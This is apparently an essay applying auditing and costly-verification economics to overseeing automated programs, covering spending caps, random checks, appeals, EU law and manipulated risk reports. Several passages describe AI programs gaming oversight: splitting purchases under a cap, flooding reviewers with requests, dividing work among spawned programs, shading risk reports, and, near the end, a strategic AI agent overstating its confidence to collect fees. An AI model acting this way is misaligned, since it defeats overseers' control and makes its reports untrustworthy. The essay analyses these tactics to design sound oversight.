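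Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, explain such budgets as a response to managers' private information and incentives. They find that firms can invest too little when capital is highly productive and too much when it isn't. The advertising example has the same pattern, because with a cap of 200 dollars, a campaign that should get 50 gets 200, and so does one that should get 350.

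Their manager, however, always benefits from more capital and can be one of only three types. Halac and Yared show that when a reporter always wants more, the cap with an escape clause is the best rule whenever checks are worth their cost. Such a reporter takes the largest amount available without a check, so every unchecked case gets the same amount, as in Townsend's model. If a check is worth its cost for one project, it is worth more for a project that deserves more money. Reviewing only a middle range can be worthwhile only if there is a limit to how much the reporter wants.

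In a later model in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, Harris and Raviv (1998) find that senior managers delegate more when investigating proposals costs more. Similarly, the advertising cap rises from 100 to 400 dollars as the cost of a review rises from 5 to 80 dollars.

International trade offers some large-scale evidence. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree on a maximum tariff for each product and can exceed it only after an investigation shows that imports have harmed, or are likely to harm, a domestic industry. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models this as a cap with costly verification. In the model, governments have less need to exceed a higher cap, and cheaper investigations make a lower cap worthwhile.

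In 2007, actual tariffs were below the agreed maximum for 54 percent of about 416,000 country and product combinations across 106 WTO members. Governments opened safeguard investigations, one of the main ways to exceed a cap, for only 0.39 percent of the combinations and adopted safeguards for 0.16 percent. The advertising program requests review far more often because its reviews are cheap and large needs are as common as small ones. A shop where large needs are rare should expect fewer requests.

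Beshkar and Bond also cite a finding that countries with laws against dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) have lower caps. This fits their model if such laws make investigations cheaper, though countries that pass them may differ in other ways. A comparison across products supports the model more directly. Caps are lower and safeguards more frequent for products where a country has more power to push down world prices by taxing imports, and so more to gain from a tariff that hurts others. For a shop, this suggests a tighter cap and an easier route to review for programs whose goals differ most from its own.

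### Too many requests

If a shop sets a cap of 200 dollars and a review costs 20 dollars, the program may request review of every campaign above the cap, as in the second row of the last table. Charging the program that 20 dollars, for example by taking points off the score that developers use in training, would hardly help. The program values the extra spending far more than the shop does, so the charge would deter only requests for less than about 39 dollars above the cap. To stop every request below the 400-dollar line, the charge would have to be equivalent to 120 dollars for the program.

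A charge that high would also fall on requests the shop wants to receive, so it would be better to refund it whenever a review shows that the campaign deserved more than 400 dollars. Justified requests would then cost the program nothing, which is what Halac and Yared recommend for a principal that can keep its promises. They add that a principal that can't keep them may want every request to carry some cost. The shop would still have to collect the charge after a review that found a genuine need for 300 dollars, but a fee written into the system in advance is easier to enforce than a sympathetic clerk's refusal.

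If the shop has too few clerks, it should move both the cap and the line rather than lengthen the queue. With enough clerks to review only 40 percent of campaigns, the best cap is 300 dollars and the best line is 600 dollars, the same as if a review cost 45 dollars. If the system treats an unanswered request as approved, a program can get past the cap by sending more requests than the clerks can read.

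The shop can also make requests easier to check by stating exactly what justifies one. Germany used to allow exceptions to its fiscal rule for a disturbance of the economic balance. Since 2010, as Halac and Yared describe, the clause has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve its use. For the advertising program, "a competitor has withdrawn its product" would be a better ground than "demand looks strong", since a clerk can confirm it in a minute. The shop also needs a default for inconclusive reviews. If the cap still applies in those cases, the program gains nothing by submitting requests that are hard to check.

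### Work split to stay under the cap

A program can get around a 200-dollar cap by splitting a 900-dollar campaign into five campaigns at 180 dollars each. The basic model has only one decision, so it doesn't cover this.

*Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) considers a manager who keeps finding new projects and wants to run as large a division as possible. Headquarters can audit each project at a cost. Under certain conditions, the best system limits the manager with a spending account that grows over time and a threshold on the size of each project. The manager decides on projects below the threshold and pays for them from the account.

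Suppose the shop runs 50 campaigns a week. Under the rule for 20-dollar reviews, about 20 of them go unreviewed at 200 dollars each, so a weekly account of 4,000 dollars would cover them. A program that splits a 900-dollar campaign uses up the money for four and a half others. It can still do this, but doing it repeatedly would empty the account.

The account limits the total damage but doesn't show which purchases belonged together. To catch split purchases, the shop has to apply the cap to the combined cost of everything the program buys for the same product or from the same seller within, say, a week. Spending exactly at the cap is weak evidence of splitting, because a program with a strong bias spends the whole cap on every unreviewed campaign anyway. Several purchases for the same product within an hour are much stronger evidence.

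Limits on permissions should also cover the whole task. If a program may access 100 customer records per request, it can still access 5,000 by making 50 requests. The limit should also count records accessed by any other programs it starts, since it could otherwise divide the work among them. Some actions, such as deleting a database, can do serious harm with a single command. The limit for those should be zero, so that the program always has to ask first.

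### Appeals as requests for a check

Appeals against refused refunds are also requests for a check, but they come after the decision. They are an efficient way to find wrongful refusals, because the customer usually knows whether the claim is true. If the clerk's review always reveals the truth, a customer whose kettle arrived intact can't win. Even a small effort, such as uploading a second photograph, is then enough to discourage a false appeal, while a customer who is owed 60 dollars will still find it worthwhile.

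Suppose the shop refuses 500 requests a day, 50 of them wrongly, and each review costs 5 dollars. If appealing costs the customer nothing, all 500 may as well appeal, and the shop spends 2,500 dollars a day on reviews. If only the 50 with a valid claim appeal, it spends 250 dollars and corrects the same errors.

The burden of appealing must be small compared with what is at stake. If an appeal takes effort worth 10 dollars to a customer, nobody who is owed 8 dollars will appeal, and the shop could mistake their silence for satisfaction. Appeals also work less well when people can't judge their own case. If a program rejects someone's loan application, they may not know whether it misread their income, so the lender would have to tell them which facts it relied on before it could expect useful appeals.

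### What European law requires

In the European Union, an organisation can't always decide for itself whether to offer a review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions can include refusing a loan, but probably not refunding a kettle.

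Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

On a plain reading, unflagged cases are solely automated because nobody looks at them before the decision takes effect, even though a clerk would have looked if the score had been higher. The same is true of an action below a cap. A random check changes this only if it happens before the decision takes effect, and human review of a flagged case counts only if the reviewer actually decides instead of approving whatever the program proposed. A lower threshold reduces the number of solely automated decisions, but the organisation still needs a legal basis and a way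 to appeal for those that remain.

The right to human intervention also prevents an organisation from refusing a request for review on the grounds that the likely error is too small to justify one. The organisation is then like the shop that kept its cap but could no longer refuse requests, and reviewed 80 percent of campaigns instead of 60.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the design of systems rather than with individual decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These requirements don't set a share of decisions that a person must review, so review by exception can comply.

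These duties don't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The rules also won't cover many agents, because the high-risk category includes only safety-related uses in regulated products and uses in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An advertising program is unlikely to qualify as high-risk.

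The Act requires less of the organisations that use these systems than of the companies that provide them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, users must assign oversight to competent people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly require them to implement the provider's oversight measures. For example, a provider could build in a spending cap above which the program needs approval, but a user might be free to set the cap so high that spending never reached it.

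Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the design duties suit AI agents. A stop button helps only if someone can tell in time that the agent should stop, and some actions can't be reversed. A cap avoids part of this problem because the agent must wait for approval before taking a large action. It doesn't help with harm that builds up through many small actions unless it also applies to their total.

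## Whether the promise to check is believed

Random checks keep the vendor honest only if the vendor expects them to happen. The larger shop spends 2,000 dollars a day on 400 checks. A manager could cancel tomorrow's checks and lose nothing on tomorrow's files, because the vendor will already have flagged the bad ones. But if the vendor expects the cancellation, it will stop flagging bad files.

*Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification* (Crescenzi, 2013) describes the same problem for any principal that pays for audits. If the principal knows that every report is true, it has no reason to pay for an audit, and an agent who realizes this may start to lie. In Halac and Yared's model, the principal still carries out every check the reporter asks for. A shop without any commitment decides whether to open a file after seeing the report, and opens it only if that is worth the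 money at that moment.

### A tax authority that decides after seeing the return

*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models this for income tax. Each taxpayer has a high or a low income, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax authority) can't see. Some taxpayers always tell the truth, while the others, called strategic, underreport when it pays. The IRS reads each return before deciding whether to audit it, and tries to collect as much as it can after paying for audits. In the model, the IRS can't announce an audit rate in advance, because Graetz and colleagues regard such announcements as "empty threats".

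The IRS never audits a report of high income. If strategic taxpayers underreport often enough, the IRS does best to audit every report of low income, and if they rarely underreport, it does best to audit none. Strategic taxpayers all underreport if audits are rare enough and all comply if audits are common enough. When audits are cheap enough to be worth using at all, there is only one Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. In it, strategic taxpayers underreport just often enough to make the IRS indifferent between auditing a low report and accepting it, and the IRS audits just often enough to make them indifferent between underreporting and complying. Some evasion has to remain, because otherwise the IRS would have no reason to audit.

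### The refund desk without commitment

Take the larger shop again, where 20 percent of requests are bad cases, an uncorrected error costs 50 dollars, and the vendor gains 1 dollar by passing a bad case and loses 19 if caught. Suppose the 19 dollars is lost business, so the shop doesn't receive it.

Let h be the share of bad cases that the vendor passes off as good. The unflagged files then consist of the good 80 percent of requests and a further 0.2h that are bad. The shop is indifferent about opening one of them when the expected saving equals the review cost:

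50 × 0.2h / (0.8 + 0.2h) = c, which gives h = 0.8c / (0.2(50 − c)).

At a review cost of 5 dollars, h is 44 percent. If the vendor hid a smaller share of its bad cases, the shop would stop checking and the vendor would start hiding more. If the vendor hid a larger share, the shop would open every file and the vendor would no longer benefit from hiding them.

The deterrence rule, b/(b + P), still puts the vendor's tipping point at 5 percent, and the checking rate settles there. The review cost isn't part of that rule, so it doesn't affect the rate until checking collapses.

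| Review cost | Bad cases passed off as good | Unflagged files checked | All requests reviewed | Cost per request | Cost per request with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 17% | 5% | 21% | $2.00 | $0.48 |
| $5.00 | 44% | 5% | 16% | $5.00 | $1.20 |
| $7.50 | 71% | 5% | 11% | $7.50 | $1.80 |
| $10.00 | 100% | 0–5% | 0–5% | $10.00 | $2.40 |
| $12.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $10.00 | $2.88 |

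When a review costs 5 dollars, the shop spends 56 cents per request on flagged files and 22 cents on random checks, and loses 4.22 dollars to errors that nobody catches. The total is 5 dollars, the same as reviewing everything, because each flagged file costs 5 dollars to review and each unflagged file costs 5 dollars on average whether or not the clerk opens it. The vendor's information is therefore worth nothing to the shop.

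The vendor doesn't benefit either. At a 5 percent checking rate, it earns zero on average from passing a bad case, the same as from flagging it. The shop loses 3.80 dollars a request, or 38,000 dollars a day, compared with a shop that can keep its promise.

If a review costs more than 10 dollars, the shop stops checking altogether. Even if the vendor hides every bad case, only one unflagged file in five is bad, so opening one saves 10 dollars on average. A shop that could commit to checking would still check when a review costs 12 dollars, and would pay 2.88 dollars per request instead of 10.

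I wouldn't expect a real shop to settle at exactly 44 percent. Graetz and colleagues treat their equilibrium as a guide to which way each side will respond. A shop might cut back its checks for a year, discover a run of bad refunds and then check heavily for a while.

### Why heavier penalties may not reduce evasion

Without commitment, the vendor's payoffs determine how often the shop checks, and the shop's payoffs determine how much the vendor hides. If the vendor's loss when caught doubles to 38 dollars, the checking rate falls from 5 to about 2.6 percent, but the vendor still hides 44 percent of its bad cases. Graetz and colleagues find the same pattern in tax audits. When an audited taxpayer loses time and pays fees that don't go to the government, the IRS audits less, and evasion doesn't change.

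A fine that the authority keeps does reduce evasion, because it makes audits more profitable. If the vendor paid its 19-dollar fine to the shop, finding a bad file would be worth 69 dollars to the shop instead of 50. The vendor would hide 31 percent of bad cases, and the shop's cost, net of fines, would fall to 3.81 dollars a request.

Having more honest vendors may not help either. Suppose the shop uses many vendors that it can't tell apart, and only half of them would hide a bad case. Those vendors hide 89 percent of their bad cases, so 44 percent of all bad cases are still hidden. Errors start to fall only when fewer than 44 percent of vendors would hide a bad case. Below that level, checking isn't worthwhile even if those vendors hide every bad case, so the shop stops checking. Graetz and colleagues call their version of this result provocative and warn against basing policy on it.

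If the vendor's gain and penalty are the same for every refund, it hides a larger share of bad cases when refunds are small. It hides about 10 percent of them when an error costs the shop 200 dollars, and all of them when an error costs less than 25 dollars, because a 5-dollar check is then never worthwhile. A shop that can't commit to checking should therefore expect most hidden cases to involve small refunds.

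### When the contract can change too

Insurers face this problem with false claims. *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) considers a competitive market in which insurers can't distinguish honest customers from opportunists. If insurers can't commit to their audits, honest customers are worse off, and their loss may be so large that the market shuts down.

Bourgeon and Picard (2012) give a formula for the cost in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*. Suppose that 10 percent of customers have an accident, a claim pays 1,000 dollars and an audit costs 200. In equilibrium, one claim in five is false, because at that rate an audit saves 200 dollars on average, exactly what it costs. Claims and audits together cost 125 dollars per customer, compared with 100 dollars if everyone were honest without audits.

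Insurers can respond by changing what they pay. Bourgeon and Picard show that when an insurer can't commit to auditing claims, the best simple contract pays more than the customer lost, because a larger payout gives the insurer more reason to catch false claims. They also explain why insurers might use small print to pay honest customers less. If an audit lets the insurer cut an honest claim by 10 percent on average, half as many customers file false claims. With an average cut of 20 percent, the cuts alone pay for the audits and fraud disappears. Customers dislike the uncertainty, but the best contract still includes some of these cuts.

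An insurer that could commit should do the opposite and pay a bonus to honest customers it audits. But if the refund desk paid its vendor the 20-dollar reward for each checked file found in order, checking a good file would cost the shop 25 dollars instead of 5, giving it a strong reason to check less than it promised. Bourgeon and Picard point out that an insurer paying such bonuses would prefer to hide how many claims it had verified.

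In *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), a principal contracts for production with an agent who knows whether the cost is high or low. The principal audits more often when it can't commit to an audit policy than when it can. This result differs from the refund desk's because the vendor's gain and penalty are fixed there, while Khalil's principal can redesign the contract. The principal asks a high-cost agent to produce more than it would ask for if it knew the cost. In one of Crescenzi's models, the lender similarly makes a larger loan when it can't commit, because the size of the loan helps make its checks credible.

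### What an observed checking rate shows

An outsider who looked only at random checks would see 5 percent in the first three rows of the table, while the share of hidden bad cases rose from 17 to 71 percent. The total number of reviews could also mislead a manager into thinking the program was improving, because it falls as reviews become more expensive and the vendor flags fewer cases. In the tax model, the number of audits rises instead, because the IRS audits only low reports and there are more of them.

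Comparing organizations doesn't solve the problem. Graetz and colleagues warn that evasion and audit rates affect each other, so a study that treats the audit rate as an independent cause of compliance can reach badly wrong conclusions. Frequent checking may make an organization's vendors more honest, but it may also be a response to their dishonesty.

The results of the random checks are more informative than their number. If the vendor believes the shop's promise to check, the clerks should find almost no errors. Without that commitment, when a review costs 5 dollars, they find errors in 10 percent of the unflagged files they open, just enough to cover the cost of the reviews. Random checks that pay for themselves are therefore a sign that the vendor doesn't believe the promise, although accidental errors by the program could produce the same rate.

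### A published rate and a reputation for keeping to it

The shop and the vendor deal with each other every day, which the models above leave out. Skipping the random checks saves the shop 2,000 dollars a day, but once the vendor notices and stops expecting them, the shop loses 38,000 dollars a day. A shop that expects to keep the vendor for years therefore has good reason to keep checking, if the vendor can see whether it does.

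With 8,000 unflagged files a day, the vendor would notice almost immediately if the shop cut its checking rate from 5 to 4 percent, because daily checks would drop from about 400 to 320. With 80 files a day, the vendor would need more than three weeks to be reasonably sure. Customers who file their own claims see only a few cases, so they would have to rely on figures the shop publishes. Someone else should be able to verify those figures, because the shop could save money by overstating them.

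Publishing the rate of checks has the best evidence of any remedy. The Danish audit letters changed what people declared, but publishing the rate also needs to keep a tax authority auditing once people comply, and the experiment didn't test whether it does.

### Paying for the checks in advance

A separate review budget makes the promise to check more credible if nobody can spend the money on anything else. Once the shop has hired clerks who have no other work, reviewing another file costs very little. If the shop saved only 1 dollar by skipping a check, the vendor would hide about 8 percent of its bad cases instead of 44 percent. The total cost, counting each review at its full 5 dollars, would be about 1.90 dollars a request. The separate budget stops working if a manager can move the clerks to other jobs on a busy day.

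Picard finds that insurers could reduce the problem by transferring audit costs to a common agency that covers its own costs. Shops could do something similar by paying a fixed subscription to a shared review service, so that each extra check added little or nothing to their bill.

The budget also has to be large enough for the worst case. Suppose several vendors share a budget for 450 random checks a day. If they flag every bad case, the clerks check 450 of 8,000 unflagged files, or 5.6 percent, which is enough to deter hiding. If they all hide their bad cases, there are 10,000 unflagged files and the rate falls to 4.5 percent, which is too low to deter it. Either outcome can sustain itself. Graetz and colleagues call this effect congestion. To rule out the second outcome, the shop needs to fund slightly more than 500 checks, although 400 would be enough if every vendor were honest.

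### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can have a reason to check when the shop does not. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) models a government that hands its tax audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on totals the public can see. The government does as well as it would with full commitment, and better than if it kept control of the audits and committed itself to the same totals.

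How many bad cases the vendor hides depends partly on how the shop pays the auditor. If the auditor bears the 5-dollar cost of each random check and earns 100 dollars for each hidden error it finds, the vendor hides 21 percent of bad cases instead of 44. This payment can't bring the share down to zero, because the auditor must find some errors to cover its costs. A contract that pays for a fixed number of checks could bring it to zero, as long as the shop can confirm that the auditor did them properly.

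The auditor also has to be independent of the vendor. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, show that an auditor who is easy enough to compromise can be completely useless, and that even very severe penalties for fraud don't make such audits worthwhile. They see this as an argument for external auditors. These results are theoretical, so they support using an outside auditor, but they don't show how much one would help a refund desk.

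### Giving reviewers something to find

The shop could also make checks worthwhile even when the vendor is honest. It could plant test cases with known errors among the unflagged files and pay its review team a bonus for each one found. If 5 percent of the unflagged files were test cases and the bonus was 100 dollars, opening an unflagged file would earn the team 5 dollars on average from test cases alone. Even a team that had to cover its own costs would then have a reason to keep checking.

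The closest formal support is Bourgeon and Picard's model, in which insurers are more willing to check claims because they can profit from auditing honest ones. But the insurers' extra money comes from customers, whereas the shop would be paying its own staff. Test cases can therefore motivate a review team, but they don't stop the owner from cancelling the whole program. Without field evidence, I would treat test cases as a supplement to a protected budget.

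Random checks can also be worth doing for the information they provide. In the 1980s, the IRS intensively audited randomly selected taxpayers, mainly to improve how it chose which other returns to audit. A shop could likewise use its 400 daily checks to test whether the program's risk scores are still calibrated. This gives it a reason to continue when the checks find no errors, though testing calibration alone might require fewer checks.

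Some of the theory also changes how the audit itself works. In *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, a preliminary paper, Pollrich (2015) argues that moderate penalties and imperfect audits can both help give the principal a reason to check. With full commitment, penalties should be as high as possible or zero, and audit errors only do harm. In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) has the agent report to a mediator, who partly randomizes the contract terms and recommends whether the principal should audit. Strausz, in *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization*, also finds that when a principal cannot write audits into the contract, tying the contract to a random signal can partly make up for it. A refund desk could have an outside party make the random draw, but the full schemes would be hard to explain to a vendor.

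### A legal duty to check

If an enforced law required the shop to check 5 percent of its unflagged files, the cost in the refund example would fall from 5 dollars to 1.20 dollars a request. But a single legal rate would be too low for some vendors and needlessly high for others.

Shops would also need to believe that the regulator will inspect them, because if every shop obeyed, inspections would find nothing and the regulator would have little reason to continue them. The regulator's promise is easier to keep than the shop's, since checking a log of random draws takes much less work than having clerks reopen the files. But the log records only that a clerk opened a file, so a shop could save money and still comply by having its clerks spend ten seconds on each one.

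## Reports that can be manipulated

Even if a shop keeps its promise to check, it still relies on the program's reports to choose most of the files its clerks open. Those reports can understate the risk in several ways.

The reporter can misstate its confidence. A program might estimate a 12 percent risk that a refund is wrong and report 9 percent, or its vendor might subtract 3 percentage points before passing the figure on.

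Someone can also alter what the program reads. If a customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, the program may accurately report a low risk for the file it was given. A vendor could get the same result by removing a claim form question whose answers tend to raise the score. Car makers did something similar with defeat devices, which reduced a car's emissions only during regulators' tests.

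Training that rewards unflagged completions can also push the reported risks down without anybody intending it.

These problems need different remedies. A log of the program's own estimates would expose a vendor that subtracts 3 points, but it wouldn't expose a false photograph, because the photograph would lower the estimate itself. A fine gives the vendor a reason to stop subtracting, but it corrects a habit the program learned in training only if the vendor finds the habit and retrains the program.

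### What shading costs the refund desk

In the shop with evenly spread risks, where a review costs 5 dollars and an error costs 50, shading that lowers every report by 4 percentage points costs the shop as much as the same bias would if no one had manipulated the reports. If the shop knows about the shading, it can correct for it by setting its review threshold at 6 percent.

| Reports | Threshold | True risk at which review starts | Cost per request |
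|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 10% | $3.75 |
| All 4 points too low | 10% | 14% | $3.95 |
| All 4 points too low | 6% | 10% | $3.75 |
| Half 4 points too low | 10% | 10% for some, 14% for others | $3.85 |
| Half 4 points too low | 8% | 8% for some, 12% for others | $3.80 |

When only half of the reports are shaded low and the shop can't tell which, the best single threshold is 8 percent. Clerks then open some honest files that weren't worth opening, while some shaded files with a risk of almost 12 percent go through. These errors cost 5 cents a request, or 500 dollars a day.

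In this example, the loss that remains after the best adjustment is 125 times the variance of the shading. The shop can correct for the average shading but not for the differences between cases. A shop that knew about its vendor's shading would therefore lose less if the vendor shaded every report by 4 points than if it shaded a random half of them by 4 points.

Correcting for shading that didn't happen is also expensive. If the shop lowered its threshold to 6 percent and the reports were honest, it would pay 3.95 dollars a request, the same as if it had ignored real shading of 4 points.

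Lowering the threshold works only if the vendor doesn't respond by shading its reports more. It would do so if shading had no downside, so the shop needs something that makes larger distortions worse for the vendor.

### When shading costs the reporter something

Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, discusses costly state verification alongside a second approach, *costly state falsification*, in which the policyholder spends resources on making a false claim that the insurer won't detect.

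*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) presents the standard model. As in Townsend's model, one party is risk-averse and has an uncertain income, and the other is risk-neutral. Both can see the income, but the risk-averse party can pay to make it look different. The best contract that leaves no reason to falsify keeps the payment constant over a range of low incomes. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income.

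The payment can't rise faster because the borrower would then gain by hiding income. If hiding a dollar costs the borrower 30 cents, a contract that takes 40 cents of each extra dollar makes hiding worthwhile, and one that takes 25 cents doesn't. To keep the borrower honest, the lender would have to share less of the risk. Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract overall may accept some falsification, though never at the highest incomes.

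*Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) studies how to design insurance contracts that curtail fraud. *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) applies the falsification model to people who claim against another driver's insurer. The insurer sees only the size of the claim, and auditing can't deter exaggeration. The insurer's best policy is to underpay at the margin, so that claiming another 1,000 dollars raises the payment by less than 1,000 dollars. The threat of lawsuits limits how much the insurer can underpay.

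Crocker and Tennyson tested this using a 1987 survey of about 13,000 injury claims that 34 American car insurers had settled, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Study* (2002). About three quarters of the claims involved a sprain, which is hard for a doctor to confirm or rule out. University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* presents the results as support for the theory that insurers hold back payment to make padding less profitable. But insurers might also pay less for sprains because they doubt the injuries are real, and that would look much the same in the data. In either case, honest claimants with real sprains are paid less.

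### A flatter rule for the refund desk

The shop can make its own rule less steep. Suppose the vendor earns a dollar for each unflagged case, and each percentage point it takes off a reported risk costs it 25 cents, perhaps in staff time spent tidying up the file. It will then lower a report by up to 4 points, but only if that gets the case under the threshold. If the threshold is 10 percent, the vendor reports every case with a true risk between 10 and 14 percent as just under 10, and reports all other cases truthfully.

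Moving the cut-off to 6 percent again brings the shop's cost back to 3.75 dollars. The vendor now shades its reports on the 2,000 requests a day with a risk between 6 and 10 percent, but the shop knows this, and the right files still reach the clerks. The shading costs the vendor an average of 50 cents per request, or 1,000 dollars a day, which it will try to recover through its price.

Alternatively, the shop could let the chance of a review rise gradually, from zero at a reported risk of 8 percent to certainty at 12 percent. Each point of shading then lowers the chance of a review by 25 percentage points. This saves the vendor 25 cents, the same amount the shading costs, so a slightly gentler slope makes honest reporting the better choice. The shop reviews a few files it should have passed and passes a few it should have reviewed, which costs about 1.7 cents a request, or 167 dollars a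 day.

The gradual rule also helps when only some vendors can shade their reports. In that case, a single threshold of 8 percent left a loss of 5 cents a request. The gradual rule costs 1.7 cents whatever the mix of vendors, as long as its slope is gentle enough for the vendor that can shade most cheaply.

If small amounts of shading are very easy, the vendor has a reason to shade a little under any slope. If large amounts are very easy too, the slope would have to be so gentle that the risk score hardly affected which files the clerks opened. The shop would then do better to look for information that the vendor can't change.

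### Checks aimed by information the reporter does not control

Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, ask why insurers always investigate certain claims and pay the others directly, when theorists since Townsend have recommended random checks. Insurers look for red flags, which are features more common in fraudulent claims than in honest ones.

In the model, some policyholders who have had no accident file a claim. Their decision depends on the chance of getting caught and on their aversion to dishonesty, the second of which the insurer can't observe. Each claim comes with a pattern of red flags. The insurer ranks the patterns by how much more often they occur in fraudulent claims than in honest ones, and the best policy is to investigate every claim whose pattern ranks above a cut-off. Defrauders can't foresee which red flags a false claim will raise, so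 the checks are random from their point of view, even though the insurer doesn't choose claims at random.

This could make deterrence much cheaper at the refund desk. In the earlier shop example, 20 percent of requests are bad cases and the program can identify them. If the vendor gains a dollar by passing a bad case and loses only a dollar when caught, the clerks have to open half of the unflagged files at random to deter this, for a total cost of $3.00 a request.

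Suppose the courier records whether each parcel arrived damaged, and the record shows no damage for 60 percent of bad requests and 5 percent of good ones. If the clerks open every unflagged file with a no-damage record, a bad request has a 60 percent chance of being checked, which is enough to deter the vendor. The clerks open only 5 percent of the good files, and the total falls to 1.20 dollars.

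The vendor must not see the courier's record before reporting. If it does, it will flag the bad cases where the record says "undamaged" and pass all the others. Errors worth 4 dollars a request then go through, and the total cost rises to 4.80 dollars, almost as much as reviewing everything.

Dionne and colleagues extend the model to defrauders who can suppress some red flags. A red flag remains useful as long as it appears more often in fraudulent claims than in honest ones. Suppose a receipt is normally missing from 40 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of honest ones. If half of the defrauders learn to produce a receipt, it will still be missing from 20 percent of fraudulent claims, so the insurer should keep using the flag but give it less weight. Once three quarters of the defrauders can produce a receipt, the flag is worthless because receipts are missing equally often from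 fraudulent and honest claims.

Dionne and colleagues applied the model to car theft and collision claims at a large European insurer. Its investigators had received 857 suspicious files and classed 673 of them as established or suspected fraud. The researchers compared these with about 1,000 ordinary claims and found 13 useful red flags, which can combine in 8,192 ways. They set the overall share of fraud at 8 percent, the insurer's estimate.

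An average claim cost 1,284 euros and an investigation cost 280. The best policy investigated 9.2 percent of claims, including 67 percent of the fraudulent ones and 4 percent of the honest ones. About 58 percent of the investigations found fraud. On half a million claims, the policy would save 21 million euros of the 51 million lost to fraud.

These figures ignore deterrence, because nobody knew how strongly policyholders would respond to more investigations. Without deterrence, the rule is to investigate when the chance of fraud exceeds 280/1,284, or about 22 percent, which is the same c/L threshold as for honest scores. The saving could be larger if investigations discourage fraud, but it could also be smaller, because Dionne and colleagues counted every suspected case as fraud and assumed investigators never make mistakes. The fraudulent files also came from claims staff had already found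 suspicious, so the red flags may partly describe what staff look for and miss the kinds of fraud they overlook.

To deter fraud, the insurer should investigate some claims even when it expects to recover less than 280 euros. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an investigation unit shouldn't be a profit center, because a profit center would drop those claims. A fixed bonus for each fraud found has a similar fault, because it draws investigators toward the customer groups where fraud is easiest to find. They recommend a larger bonus where the success rate is lower.

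### Which reports deserve the same chance of a check

A score uses both information from the reporter and records that the reporter can't change. Research on *strategic classification* studies how people adjust the information a classifier uses to get a better decision. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) adds audits to this problem. One of the paper's examples is homelessness services, where an agency combines government records with applicants' accounts of their own history.

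In their model, the agency publishes its scoring formula and gives help to everyone who scores above a threshold. It can audit a limited number of applicants. Anyone caught lying loses the help and pays a penalty. Without audits, the agency can rely on honest answers only if the score ignores everything that applicants report about themselves, which may discard useful information.

With audits, the best rule treats reports in three ways:

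- If the records alone guarantee that the applicant qualifies, the agency never audits.
- If the report contradicts what is possible given the records, the agency always audits.
- Every other successful applicant faces the same chance of an audit.

Every report in the third group has the same chance of being audited because every lie that gets an applicant over the threshold is worth the same. If the agency audited some of these reports less often, liars would choose those. The rule can be hard to apply because, with a complicated scoring formula, it may be computationally infeasible to work out which applicants would qualify no matter what they reported.

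Suppose that 3,000 of the refund desk's 8,000 unflagged requests concern a recalled kettle, and the shop owes those customers a refund regardless of what is in the file. The clerks should skip those requests. The usual 400 checks then cover 8 percent of the remaining 5,000 requests instead of 5 percent of all 8,000.

The advice to concentrate on red flags applies to evidence that the vendor can't choose, such as the courier's record. Among reports that the vendor can choose freely, the shop should spread its checks evenly, unless some false reports are worth more to the vendor than others.

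### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models how an AI system would report its own confidence if it gained from doing a task itself, and then puts a language model in that situation. None of the work discussed above shows how a system would report under that incentive.

A user has two tasks, one after the other. She can do each one herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay an AI agent a fee to do it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports it as high or low. In the experiment, a completed task is worth 1.00, her effort costs 0.50 and the fee is 0.10. The agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones.

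Delegating an easy task earns the user 0.75 on average, compared with 0.50 for doing it herself. Delegating a hard one earns her only 0.05. She should therefore delegate when the chance of success is above 60 percent. If she believes a false report of high confidence on a hard task, she loses 0.45, nearly twice the 0.25 she gains by delegating an easy one.

She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one wants only to collect fees. She also doesn't know the agent's ability, meaning how often its tasks are easy. She learns whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates, and she can't fine it or withhold the fee. The agent's only reason for restraint is that she might not hire it for the second task.

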